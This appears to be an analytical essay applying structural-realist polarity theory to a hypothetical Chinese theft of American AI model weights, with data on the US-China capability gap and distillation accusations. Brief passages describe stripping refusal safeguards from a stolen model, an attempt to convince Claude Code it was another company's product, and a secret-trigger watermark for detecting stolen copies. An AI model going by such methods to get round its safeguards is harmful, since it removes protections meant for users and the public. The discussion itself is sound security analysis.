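Hopf's comparison at least is not confounded by nuclear weapons, but Europe probably did not have exactly two great powers after 1521, when France, the Ottoman Empire and Charles V were all fighting major wars. In an exchange with Hopf, *Polarity and International Stability* (1993), Manus Midlarsky offered another explanation, that the effect of the number of powers depends on the scarcity of what they want. Hopf replied that this might be compatible with his own account.

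Wars between great powers are rare, so statistical studies need to cover long periods, and each needs a numerical measure of bipolarity. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* uses data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, measured about every five years. It counts a system as bipolar in power if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. By this measure, major powers went to war with each other about as often in bipolar years as in multipolar ones. The system was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars between major powers began in those years. But the wars differed greatly in size. Three-quarters of those that began in multipolar years were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

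This fits Waltz's account of 1914. But Wayman's measure is much looser than Waltz's idea of a pole. If the system was bipolar for two-thirds of those 150 years, it must have been bipolar for about 80 of the years before 1945, a period Waltz considered multipolar. So the study mostly shows what happens when power is concentrated in two of five or six states.

Wayman also separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances, and found almost no correlation between the two. He found that wars in the twentieth century became worse after the major powers had gathered into two tight blocs, while roughly the opposite was true in the nineteenth. Deutsch and Singer had argued for several powers largely because shifting friendships soften conflicts. Wayman concluded that they and Waltz could both be right, because two dominant powers might limit the size of wars while two rigid blocs made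 war more likely.

Results over a longer period fit Waltz's theory better. *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (Thompson 1986) covers 1494 to 1983 and finds that wars between global powers were much more likely in multipolar years than in bipolar ones, though in some periods bipolar years were as prone to these wars as multipolar ones. Wars were least likely when one state was clearly ahead or nearly so, which counts against the case for theft. If the United States now has a clear lead, Thompson's figures suggest that a theft that erased it would move the world from the safest arrangement to the second safest, though the difference between the two was slight.

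Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, measured how unevenly the major powers shared their combined capabilities. He found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and rarer at both ends. Earlier researchers had looked for a straight-line relationship and reached no consensus. He also found that the effect of inequality among the major powers depended on how many of them there were, and that the effect of their number depended on how unequal they were. His results suggest that making the two strongest states more equal could make war more or less frequent, depending on how concentrated power was to begin with.

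### Whether the Cold War was bipolar

All of this assumes that the Cold War was bipolar. Wagner (1993), in *What was bipolarity?*, argued that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that states in the Cold War did not always behave as the common definitions would lead us to expect. He thought the period was distinctive instead because the Soviet Union came close to dominating Eurasia in peacetime, a position that earlier states had reached only by winning a series of wars. He argued that this explained what others had attributed to bipolarity, along with some things bipolarity could not explain.

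Structural realists could reply that Wagner has described only one side of bipolarity. The Soviet position mattered so much because no state in Europe or Asia could balance it alone, so the United States had to, which is Waltz's second premise. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves out geography. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, so the threat to West Germany was obvious without any theory. China has no army in a comparable position, and stealing an AI model would not give it one.

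Richard Ned Lebow, an American political scientist, disputed when bipolarity began. In *The long peace, the end of the cold war* he argued that by the realists' own measures the Soviet Union in the late 1940s was closer to Britain than to the United States. American intelligence at the time described the Red Army as badly equipped, badly led and unable to supply a major offensive in Western Europe. Yet Lebow considered these the tensest years of the Cold War, with the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War. If the world was not yet bipolar, he argued, bipolarity cannot have kept the peace then. Morgenthau, himself a realist, thought bipolarity arrived in the mid-1950s at the earliest, as Lebow notes in a later article.

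The best structural-realist answer is that poles need not be equal on every measure. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a realist article on war in systems with three great powers, points out that everyone accepted Austria-Hungary and Italy as great powers before the Second World War although their industry lagged. The Soviet Union's claim to be a great power rested on its armed forces. Waltz could add that no other state came close to the United States or the Soviet Union after 1945. This answer is persuasive about the 1960s but less so about 1948, when American intelligence had doubts about the Soviet armed forces.

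Lebow's dates could also support the case for theft. According to one estimate cited by E-International Relations, the Soviet Union did not reach military parity with the United States until about 1970. The worst crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came before then, when the Americans were far ahead. Later scares included a worldwide American nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, but none was as dangerous as the Cuban crisis. This would fit the idea that equality calms rivals. By 1970, though, both sides also had satellites, missiles that could survive a first strike, and the memory of the Cuban crisis, so it is impossible to tell from this one case how much of the calm came from equality.

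## Whether equality in AI would make the world bipolar

Many people who write about AI say "bipolar" when they mean "equal". Bipolarity concerns how many states are in the top rank, while equality concerns how two particular states compare. Britain and France today have economies and armed forces of similar size, but that does not make the world bipolar. Waltz put Soviet output at about half of America's and still counted the Soviet Union as a pole, because no third state came near it. So if China reached equality with the United States in AI through theft, that alone would not make the world bipolar. The effect would depend partly on how many poles there already are, which scholars dispute.

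### The dispute over the present number of poles

Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argues that China is already a superpower. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), her colleagues at Dartmouth College, argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the United States is still the only one.

Lind complains that people argue over whether China has "risen" without saying how much power a great power needs. To find a threshold, she took a list of the great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree. For each decade, she calculated each one's strength as a percentage of the leading state's, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after that. The middle half of these great powers had economies between 17% and 45% as large as the leader's, and spent between 23% and 105% as much on their armed forces. Since a state could evidently be a great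 power while trailing the leader by a long way, Lind concludes that asking when China will catch up with the United States is the wrong question.

She also multiplies each country's total output by its output per person, so that a large but poor country does not score too highly. China's total output is higher than America's when adjusted for lower Chinese prices, but its output per person is less than a third of the American level. Its combined score is 36%. The political scientist Michael Beckley had used the same measure to argue that China lagged far behind. Lind replies that the median great power since 1820 scored only 15%.

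No third country passes all of Lind's tests. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but small armed forces, while India and Russia are near the economic thresholds but far below the military spending threshold. In *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), she again describes the United States and China as the world's only great powers. Tunsjø, in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics*, also sees a bipolar world. He thinks the gap between the United States and China is narrowing while the gap between China and any third power is widening.

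A weakness of Lind's threshold is that her list for 1950 to 1990 has six great powers, including Britain, France and Germany, while Waltz would have counted only the United States and the Soviet Union. Because her threshold is lower than his, she needs a separate test for superpowers, which is that they must be far ahead of the next state down. China passes, but the test doesn't specify how close it has to be to the United States. The adjustment for prices also matters. At market exchange rates, China's output was 71% of America's in 2020, according to Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back*. The International Monetary Fund expected that figure to rise, but by 2024 it had fallen below two-thirds. Price-adjusted output is the better guide to what China can spend on soldiers and ships, but China has to buy foreign chips at world prices.

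Brooks and Wohlforth consider output and military spending outdated measures of power. They prefer to count what a state needs to fight anywhere in the world, such as nuclear submarines, satellites and heavy transport planes, and to look at who profits from advanced technology. Their earlier article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), explains why these things change slowly. A government can raise military spending in a year, but the equipment and skill it buys take decades to accumulate. Modern weapons are also much harder to make than those of 1950, so a rich state can no longer turn money into military strength as fast as the Soviet Union did.

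The table shows how far the choice of measure decides the answer.

| Measure | China relative to the United States | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Output, adjusted for prices, 2023 | 130% | Lind |
| Output times output per person, 2023 | 36% | Lind |
| Military spending, 2023 | 32% | Lind |
| Military personnel, 2023 | 153% | Lind |
| Output at market exchange rates, 2020 | 71% | Eurasia Group |
| Income from patents and other intellectual property, 2021 | just under 10% | Brooks and Wohlforth |
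| High-tech profits of the world's largest companies | about 11% | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Equipment for operating worldwide | under 20% in 8 of 13 categories | Brooks and Wohlforth |

Brooks and Wohlforth call the result "partial unipolarity". Joshua Shifrinson replied in *The End of the American Era* (2023) that their own indicators pointed away from unipolarity. He has a point, at least on technology. China's income from intellectual property rose from less than $1 billion in 2014 to almost $12 billion in 2021. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) answers that the United States is still far more powerful than its closest competitor, and that the system remains closer to having one pole than two.

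Both sides put China well ahead of whichever state is third, and Lind accepts that China's armed forces are far from matching America's. They mostly disagree about whether a pole must be able to fight all over the world. Waltz's argument about peace does not seem to require that. It requires two states that each regard the other as the main threat, with no other state able to resist that threat in their place. The US Defense Department already calls China its "pacing challenge", and no third state could contain China if the United States withdrew. A war over Taiwan would also be fought near the Chinese coast, where Lind thinks the United States would have great difficulty using its forces effectively. Lind's answer is therefore probably the better one for applying Waltz's argument.

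Whether equality in AI would make the world bipolar is unsettled. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* lists several scholars who would abandon the concept of polarity because they think it is too narrow. In 2016, Brooks and Wohlforth thought counting poles was a poor way to track a rising state, because the count stays the same for years and then jumps. They put China in a class between the ordinary great powers and the one superpower.

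### What a theft could add

If the United States and China are already the two poles, then by Waltz's structural argument a theft would add almost no stability, because whatever calm bipolarity brings existed before the theft. The drawbacks of bipolarity would also predate the theft. Lind blames the arrival of bipolarity for worsening relations between the two countries, and quotes the political scientist Barry Posen's description of bipolarity as "a system of chronic overreaction".

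The theft might still affect the gap between China and the third-ranking state, which Tunsjø also considers. If China kept the stolen model to itself, it would pull further ahead of India, Russia and Japan. But Chinese developers have often published the weights of their models. If the stolen weights became public, every state with enough chips could use them, and AI would do less to set the two leading powers apart from the rest.

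The theft could matter more if Brooks and Wohlforth are right that there is only one pole, since equality in AI might then create a second. They would doubt that it could, because in their 2016 article they divide power into military, economic and technological capacity and argue that no single element is enough, as each depends on the others.

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of whether one technology can make a state a pole. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, yet Waltz did not count any of them as a pole. He argued in 1979 that the bomb could not lift a state into the top rank because it left the economic basis of national power unchanged. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third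 or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

AI might be an exception to Waltz's reasoning because it could change the economic basis of power. Unlike a warhead, an AI model that does the work of engineers and scientists can raise output. Even so, equal AI would do much to bring the two states level only if it adds to each state's power rather than multiplying it. Suppose American power scores 100 and Chinese power 65. If the same model triples both, the scores become 300 and 195, and China is still at 65% of the American level. If it adds 200 to each, the scores become 300 and 265, and China is at 88%.

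Additive growth is possible if AI becomes so productive that older advantages hardly matter. It would also require China to use the model as effectively as the United States does, which depends on chips as well as the copied file. Military equipment would still lag. Brooks and Wohlforth count 68 American nuclear submarines and 12 Chinese ones. If China added four a year and the United States none, China would need 14 years to draw level, and its submarines would also have to become much quieter. AI could speed up design, but shipyards would still have to build the hulls. So if there is only one pole now, a theft could perhaps begin to create a second, but it could not finish the process in the weeks it takes to copy and install a model.

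### "Bipolar" as AI companies use it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "bipolar" and "unipolar" differently from Waltz. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and many Americans took it as proof that restrictions on chip sales had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that R1 made the restrictions more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, which he called a bipolar world. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, which he called a unipolar world.

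Amodei therefore counts poles by which countries have one technology. On Lind's definition, Amodei's unipolar world could still have two poles, with one of them behind in AI. Amodei also does not expect his bipolar world to be stable. Even if the US and China were level in AI, he thinks China could probably put more talent, money and attention into military uses. Together with its industrial base, this could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

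So Amodei sees the American lead in AI as making up for Chinese strengths elsewhere. If he is right, equality in AI would tilt the overall balance toward China. His weakest premise is that China would do better at turning AI into military power, which he gives a sentence or two and no evidence. China has far more shipyards and factories, but by Lind's figures it spends about a third as much on its armed forces as the United States, and Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the conversion is slow and hard for any country.

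A critic at 404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, objected that Amodei's two worlds are not the only choices. If China stole the best model but could not get millions of chips, the result would fit neither world, because China would have the same AI as the United States but be able to run much less of it.

Anthropic avoids the word "bipolar" in its two scenarios for 2028. In the one it favors, the United States has widened its lead to 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly the gap that outside testers measured in 2026. "Neck-and-neck" in Anthropic's sense therefore does not require equality. Anthropic thinks China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and army. On this view, a theft that closed the remaining gap would matter less than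 how quickly each country put its models to use.

Anthropic's case for a large lead resembles Wohlforth's case for a single dominant power. Anthropic argues in its policy paper that an overwhelming American advantage would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression," would give Washington leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI, and would offer the best prospects for talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. The argument is plausible in one respect, since a state that expects to lose a war has good reason not to start one.

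The weakest premise in the argument for an American lead is that the state behind will respond by cooperating. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles when Khrushchev threatened West Berlin and when he sent missiles to Cuba. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until the controls were working. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, when Soviet forces had roughly caught up. A lead of 12 to 24 months would also make American models more worth stealing.

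The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reach the opposite conclusion about parity. Their 2025 essay for the national security site Lawfare, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describes a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 against an opponent at mile 0 should probably run. If both start at mile 0 and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because each would otherwise have a roughly even chance of being shot. Even if the expected payoff were decent, a cautious person would not take that gamble.

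Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that the gains grow faster as the lead widens. In their example, AI that is 5% better than the rival's brings a 5% gain, while AI that is 10% better brings a 20% gain, so the leader has reason to keep racing. But when two states are level, the next step ahead is worth the least, and each can cancel the other's gains by spending as much. Goldstein and Salib conclude that both should prefer to stop racing. They propose a joint laboratory, with equal control and equal shares of the profits, that would give both countries the most powerful AI at the same time.

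Their arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. The first 5% is worth only 5, but a government needs it to reach the next 5%, which is worth 15. A government that considers both gains might therefore compete hardest for the lead when neither side has it, especially if it thinks the rival would give up after falling behind. Whether parity calms the race depends on whether each side expects the other to keep matching its spending.

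The argument depends most, though, on both sides being able to trust an agreement to stop. Goldstein and Salib say that if winning and losing were the only options, each runner should "run like mad". With no authority to enforce the agreement, each state would suspect the other of racing in secret. They answer that the most powerful systems need industrial facilities too large to hide, and that the two governments would only have to be sure that the joint laboratory was ahead of every other. As a precedent they cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. They admit that its checks had broken down by the time they wrote, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

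Goldstein and Salib had in mind a China that had caught up mainly through its own work. They say that OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek distilled one of its models, if true, would cast doubt on whether Chinese laboratories could build the best models from scratch. A theft would make their proposal harder to accept. The United States would have to share a laboratory with a state that had just stolen from an American one, and China, already having the model, might see less reason to sign an agreement.

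## What theft equalizes, and for how long

Goldstein and Salib argue that two rivals who are level stay level because each can match the other's spending. A state that caught up by theft might not be able to match the leader's spending. It would have the leader's model but not the chips, people and methods that produced it, while the leader kept using them to build a better one.

### What a copy of the weights contains

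RAND, an American policy research organization, wrote in a 2024 report that weights "encode the core capabilities" of a model. A thief who copied them would therefore get everything the model can do on that day. A model that finds flaws in banking software for its American developer will find the same flaws for Chinese intelligence. Starting to run the stolen model takes fairly few chips. Some 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips would have enough memory to hold one the size of Kimi K3, which is 2.8 terabytes.

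The thief could also train the copy further. Laboratories teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief would want to undo that. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from a published model. The thief could then train the copy on military data or use it to teach smaller models, and no American company could cut off its access. Documents that Reuters reviewed, in an article carried by MyJoyOnline, show researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army already distilling American systems into specialized models that run locally on modest hardware.

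Four things stay behind in the American laboratory:

- the chips on which the developer trained the model and runs it;
- the staff who built it and know what they tried that failed;
- the methods the developer has not published, apart from those the weights give away;
- the next model, which the developer has probably already begun to train.

The unpublished methods may matter most over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer without the last year's methods would need almost three times as much compute to train an equal model. If it also had only a fifth of the leader's compute, its effective compute would be about a fourteenth of the leader's.

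Gaining only the weights, and no new methods, is close to the worst case for the thief. Chinese developers invent methods of their own, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights reveal some of the techniques behind them. They also think methods are harder to guard than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A state able to copy the weights could probably collect some of the methods too, and it would have good reason to, because stolen methods would keep speeding up its progress after the one-time gain from the weights.

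Compute is harder to steal in bulk. Smugglers do move chips into China, and Anthropic cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, but stealing a file doesn't add to the supply of chips. Anthropic also argues that a shortage of chips slows the search for better methods, since researchers need compute to run experiments. Justin Lin of Alibaba, a Chinese competitor, described the same problem in remarks quoted by Egypt Independent, saying that American companies were putting "massive compute into next-gen research" while his own side was "relatively stretched thin".

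### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading American laboratory's model weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities cracking into American networks to extract frontier models, but it was reporting on a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The passage Lawfare quotes from that memorandum describes campaigns to "distill" American systems, which took the systems' answers rather than their weights.

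The most detailed accusation came from the NSA, CISA and FBI on September 8. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, they named MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. According to the agencies, the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers, and extracted the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before they answer. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that it was a MiniMax product.

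China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models. American developers certainly use Chinese models too, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent ones building products on Chinese open models. But anyone may download an open model, and the American agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to companies disguising who they are and taking capabilities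 that the owner has restricted, and the ministry's defense of the technique does not address that objection.

Chen and Li also complain, with more justification, that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. Data from them could only have gone into later versions. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, but it suggests that somebody assembled the list carelessly.

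The two governments disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap, and so do people in the industry. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both statements appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The sources on each side have an interest in the account they gave, so both claims should be checked against other evidence.

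Kimi K3 is the best single case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. When it came out in July, the German broadcaster DW reported that it rivaled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. So within months, Moonshot came close on some tests to the model it is accused of learning from. The House Homeland Security Committee cites another case, a September report by an American developer that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Its own example shows a lag of about five months, which is slightly shorter but still not parity.

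Distillation also has limits. Kratsios wrote that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. The Reuters review says the same and adds that distillation does not remove the need for advanced chips. Developers can use it to transfer chosen skills cheaply. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by those ahead of them.

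That warning would apply less to a thief who had the weights, since the thief would start from the whole model. But it suggests why a follower can look faster than it is. A developer several months behind can move faster partly because it can learn from existing models. If it caught up, it would have no leader to copy and would have to find the next improvement with its own researchers and chips.

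### Waltz on borrowed technology

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz thought that latecomers could no longer close gaps by borrowing technology as they had in the past. German steelmakers, for example, adopted an English process for using phosphorus-rich ore around 1880, and by the mid-1890s Germany was making more steel than Britain. Two of Waltz's reasons for thinking this had changed bear directly on AI. Complex technologies come as a whole, so a state cannot use one part without the industries and skills around it. Rapid change also lengthens lags, because by the time a follower has mastered one generation of a technology, the leader is working on another.

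The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows that copying a design takes time and that the leader can move ahead in the meantime. Several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Stalin kept them and ordered his engineers to copy them. Although the engineers had an intact aircraft to take apart, Soviet factories still had to learn to make the alloys, tires and electronics, and the copy, the Tu-4, did not fly until May 1947. By the end of that year the United States was flying a prototype jet bomber.

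A single foreign part could sometimes close a gap during the Cold War, provided that the country copying it was already good at making everything else. Britain sold the Soviet Union some of its best jet engines in 1946. Soviet engineers copied them and fitted the copies to a fighter of their own design, the MiG-15, which outperformed most American fighters when it appeared over Korea in 1950.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli have since made an argument close to Waltz's. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare Germany's imitation of British battleships before 1914 with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. They conclude that advanced weapons are now too complex for even a peer competitor to copy easily, and that cyber espionage will not let China catch up quickly. If Chinese hackers steal the drawings for a fighter, China still has to learn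 how to build it.

The first of Waltz's reasons applies unusually weakly to a model's weights. They are the finished product, and a computer can copy them perfectly without anybody understanding how the developer trained the model. It is as if the Soviet Union could have duplicated the B-29 at no cost and needed only fuel and runways. For a model, the equivalents of fuel and runways are chips, power and data centers, and a country still needs all of them together. Huawei's chips work differently from Nvidia's, so Chinese engineers might have to adapt the software before a stolen model ran well on them.

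Waltz's second reason, fast technological change, applies to stolen weights too, but not immediately. Copying the B-29 was slow because learning to manufacture it took years. A state that copies weights might be using them within weeks, so fast change does not hurt it at first. After that, fast change works as Waltz said, because the copy matches the best model only until the leader finishes a better one, which happens sooner when the leader is improving quickly.

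### A gap that closes and reopens

The following numbers are invented to show how these effects combine. Suppose China starts eight months behind, meaning that its best model matches the best American model of eight months earlier. It steals the current American model and draws level. It then improves its copy at 60 percent of the American pace, because it has fewer chips and lacks some of the methods. Each month it falls another 0.4 months behind, so it is four months behind after 10 months and eight months behind after 20, when the whole gain in quality is gone.

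China could steal again. If it took the newest model every 10 months, the gap would grow from zero to four months between thefts and average two months. The result depends on the pace, as the table shows.

| China's pace after a theft, relative to the American pace | Gap 10 months after one theft | Gap 20 months after one theft | Average gap with a theft every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
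| 0.6 | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 2 months | 4 months | 1 month |

The bottom row shows roughly what China might achieve by stealing methods as well as weights. The top row probably overstates the gap after 20 months, since China could again learn from newer American models if it were that far behind. Any delay in deploying a stolen model would widen the gap. If each copy took two months to deploy and China could not improve it in the meantime, at a pace of 0.6 the gap would range from two to six months and average four, twice the average without the delay.

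All of this assumes that the second theft is as easy as the first, which seems optimistic for the thief. A laboratory that discovered the first theft would change its defenses, probably with help from the US government. If it didn't discover the theft, it would have less reason to change them, and the thief might keep using the same way in.

Even if theft gave both sides equally good models, the side with less compute would run fewer copies. With a fifth of the compute, China could run about a fifth as many copies of the same model. If American agencies ran 100,000 copies to look for software flaws, Chinese agencies would run 20,000, and a search that took the Americans a week would take the Chinese five. The gap may be larger. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio,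 Chinese agencies would run about 9,000 copies.

The number of copies of a model that a country can run matters less for some purposes. One copy can find a flaw that opens a network, and attackers do not always need a model as good as the best American one. The House Homeland Security Committee recounts how an intruder breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days this autumn, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The number of copies would matter more in a war, because both armies would want AI to handle very large amounts of intelligence and logistics at once, and the side with more chips could handle more.

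How much the returning gap matters depends on whether capability leaps during it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage only if capability leapt, because with gradual improvement others could keep roughly level. By the same reasoning, a state four months behind has something nearly as good if models improve steadily, but nothing comparable if a leap falls within those four months. Mythos Preview was at least a small leap. Anthropic says that with access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A thief who had copied the previous model just before Mythos was finished would have been level only briefly.

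The thief would know that its equality was temporary, so it might have a reason to act while it lasted. The leader, meanwhile, might not know that it had lost its lead.

### What the thief knows and the victim does not

China would learn much more from a successful theft than how to use the model. It could test the best American system without the limits developers put on outside users, and find its strengths and weaknesses. If American agencies used the same model to defend their networks, Chinese hackers could practice against it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the greater danger lies in models that laboratories use internally but have not released. A thief who took one would know about a system that most American officials had never seen.

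If Washington did not notice the theft in the illustrative example, it would still believe it had an eight-month lead. That estimate would be eight months too high on the day China started running the stolen model, and four months too high 10 months later. After 20 months it would be right again, but only because the gap had grown back to eight months. With a theft every 10 months, Washington would overestimate its lead by six months on average.

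The United States made a similar mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years before Truman hinted at it to Stalin in July 1945, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the plutonium bomb used against Nagasaki. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one, closely modeled on the Nagasaki design, in August 1949. The United States found out within days because one of its weather planes collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and Fuchs confessed the following January. Even then the two sides were far from equal, since the United States had well over a hundred bombs. Running a stolen AI model releases no radioactive dust, so a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could last longer.

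Distillation is much easier for the victim to detect than weight theft, because it happens on the victim's own computers. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A laboratory can use such records to work out which skills the other side was after, but not how well the student model learned them. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so a Chinese developer can't be sure the answers it collected are good, a problem it would not have if it had copied the weights.

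A developer could try to mark its weights. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, describes training a model to respond to a secret phrase, which the developer could then enter into a suspicious model to find out whether it was a stolen copy. This works only if the developer can access the suspicious model, and Banerjee doubts that thieves would profit from offering a stolen model to the public, so the developer might never get to test it.

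If Washington discovered the theft and kept quiet, the advantage in knowledge could pass to the Americans. They would know what China's best model could do, because they had built it, and could look for its weaknesses on their own copy. China would not know that they had found out. The Americans would still have to guess how many copies China was running and how much further it had trained the model.

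## What two rivals can know about each other's AI

If Chinese agents copied an American model and nobody noticed, Washington would overestimate its lead. But the lead is hard to measure even without theft. Expert estimates published in 2026 range from two to nine months.

The other two things Waltz expected a great power to know are clearer. American officials have little doubt that China is the rival to worry about in AI, and Chinese officials think the same of the United States. Neither can rely on a third state to counter the other. About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, with the remaining 18% shared among all other countries, according to *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026).

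Open-weight models make it harder to tell who is behind a particular attack. In a test this autumn, Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, so investigators could not infer from the use of a Chinese model that Beijing had ordered an attack. The missiles in Cuba in 1962, by contrast, were clearly Soviet. This uncertainty does not change which country either government regards as its rival.

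### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. From 2023 through December 2025, every model at the top of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The four-month lag that Epoch found in 2026 is between open-weight and closed models. That differs slightly from the gap between Chinese and American models, because some Chinese developers keep the weights of certain models private.

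CAISI, the US government's testing center, borrows its method from school examinations. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability score θ, every task has a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two points higher. CAISI finds the scores that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about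 14 times the odds. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, and the eight-month lag is GPT-5's approximate age at the time.

CAISI (2026) repeated the exercise in July for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on June 16. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of about four months.

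Other estimates vary more. Stanford University's annual AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily (2026), gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence and from Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found an estimate in DeepSeek's own technical paper. The writer Dan Wang gives a larger figure in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

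| Who made the estimate | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Data to December 2025 | 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, from the same model | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, from GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | About 3% |
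| Zhang Yaqin | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Dan Wang | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

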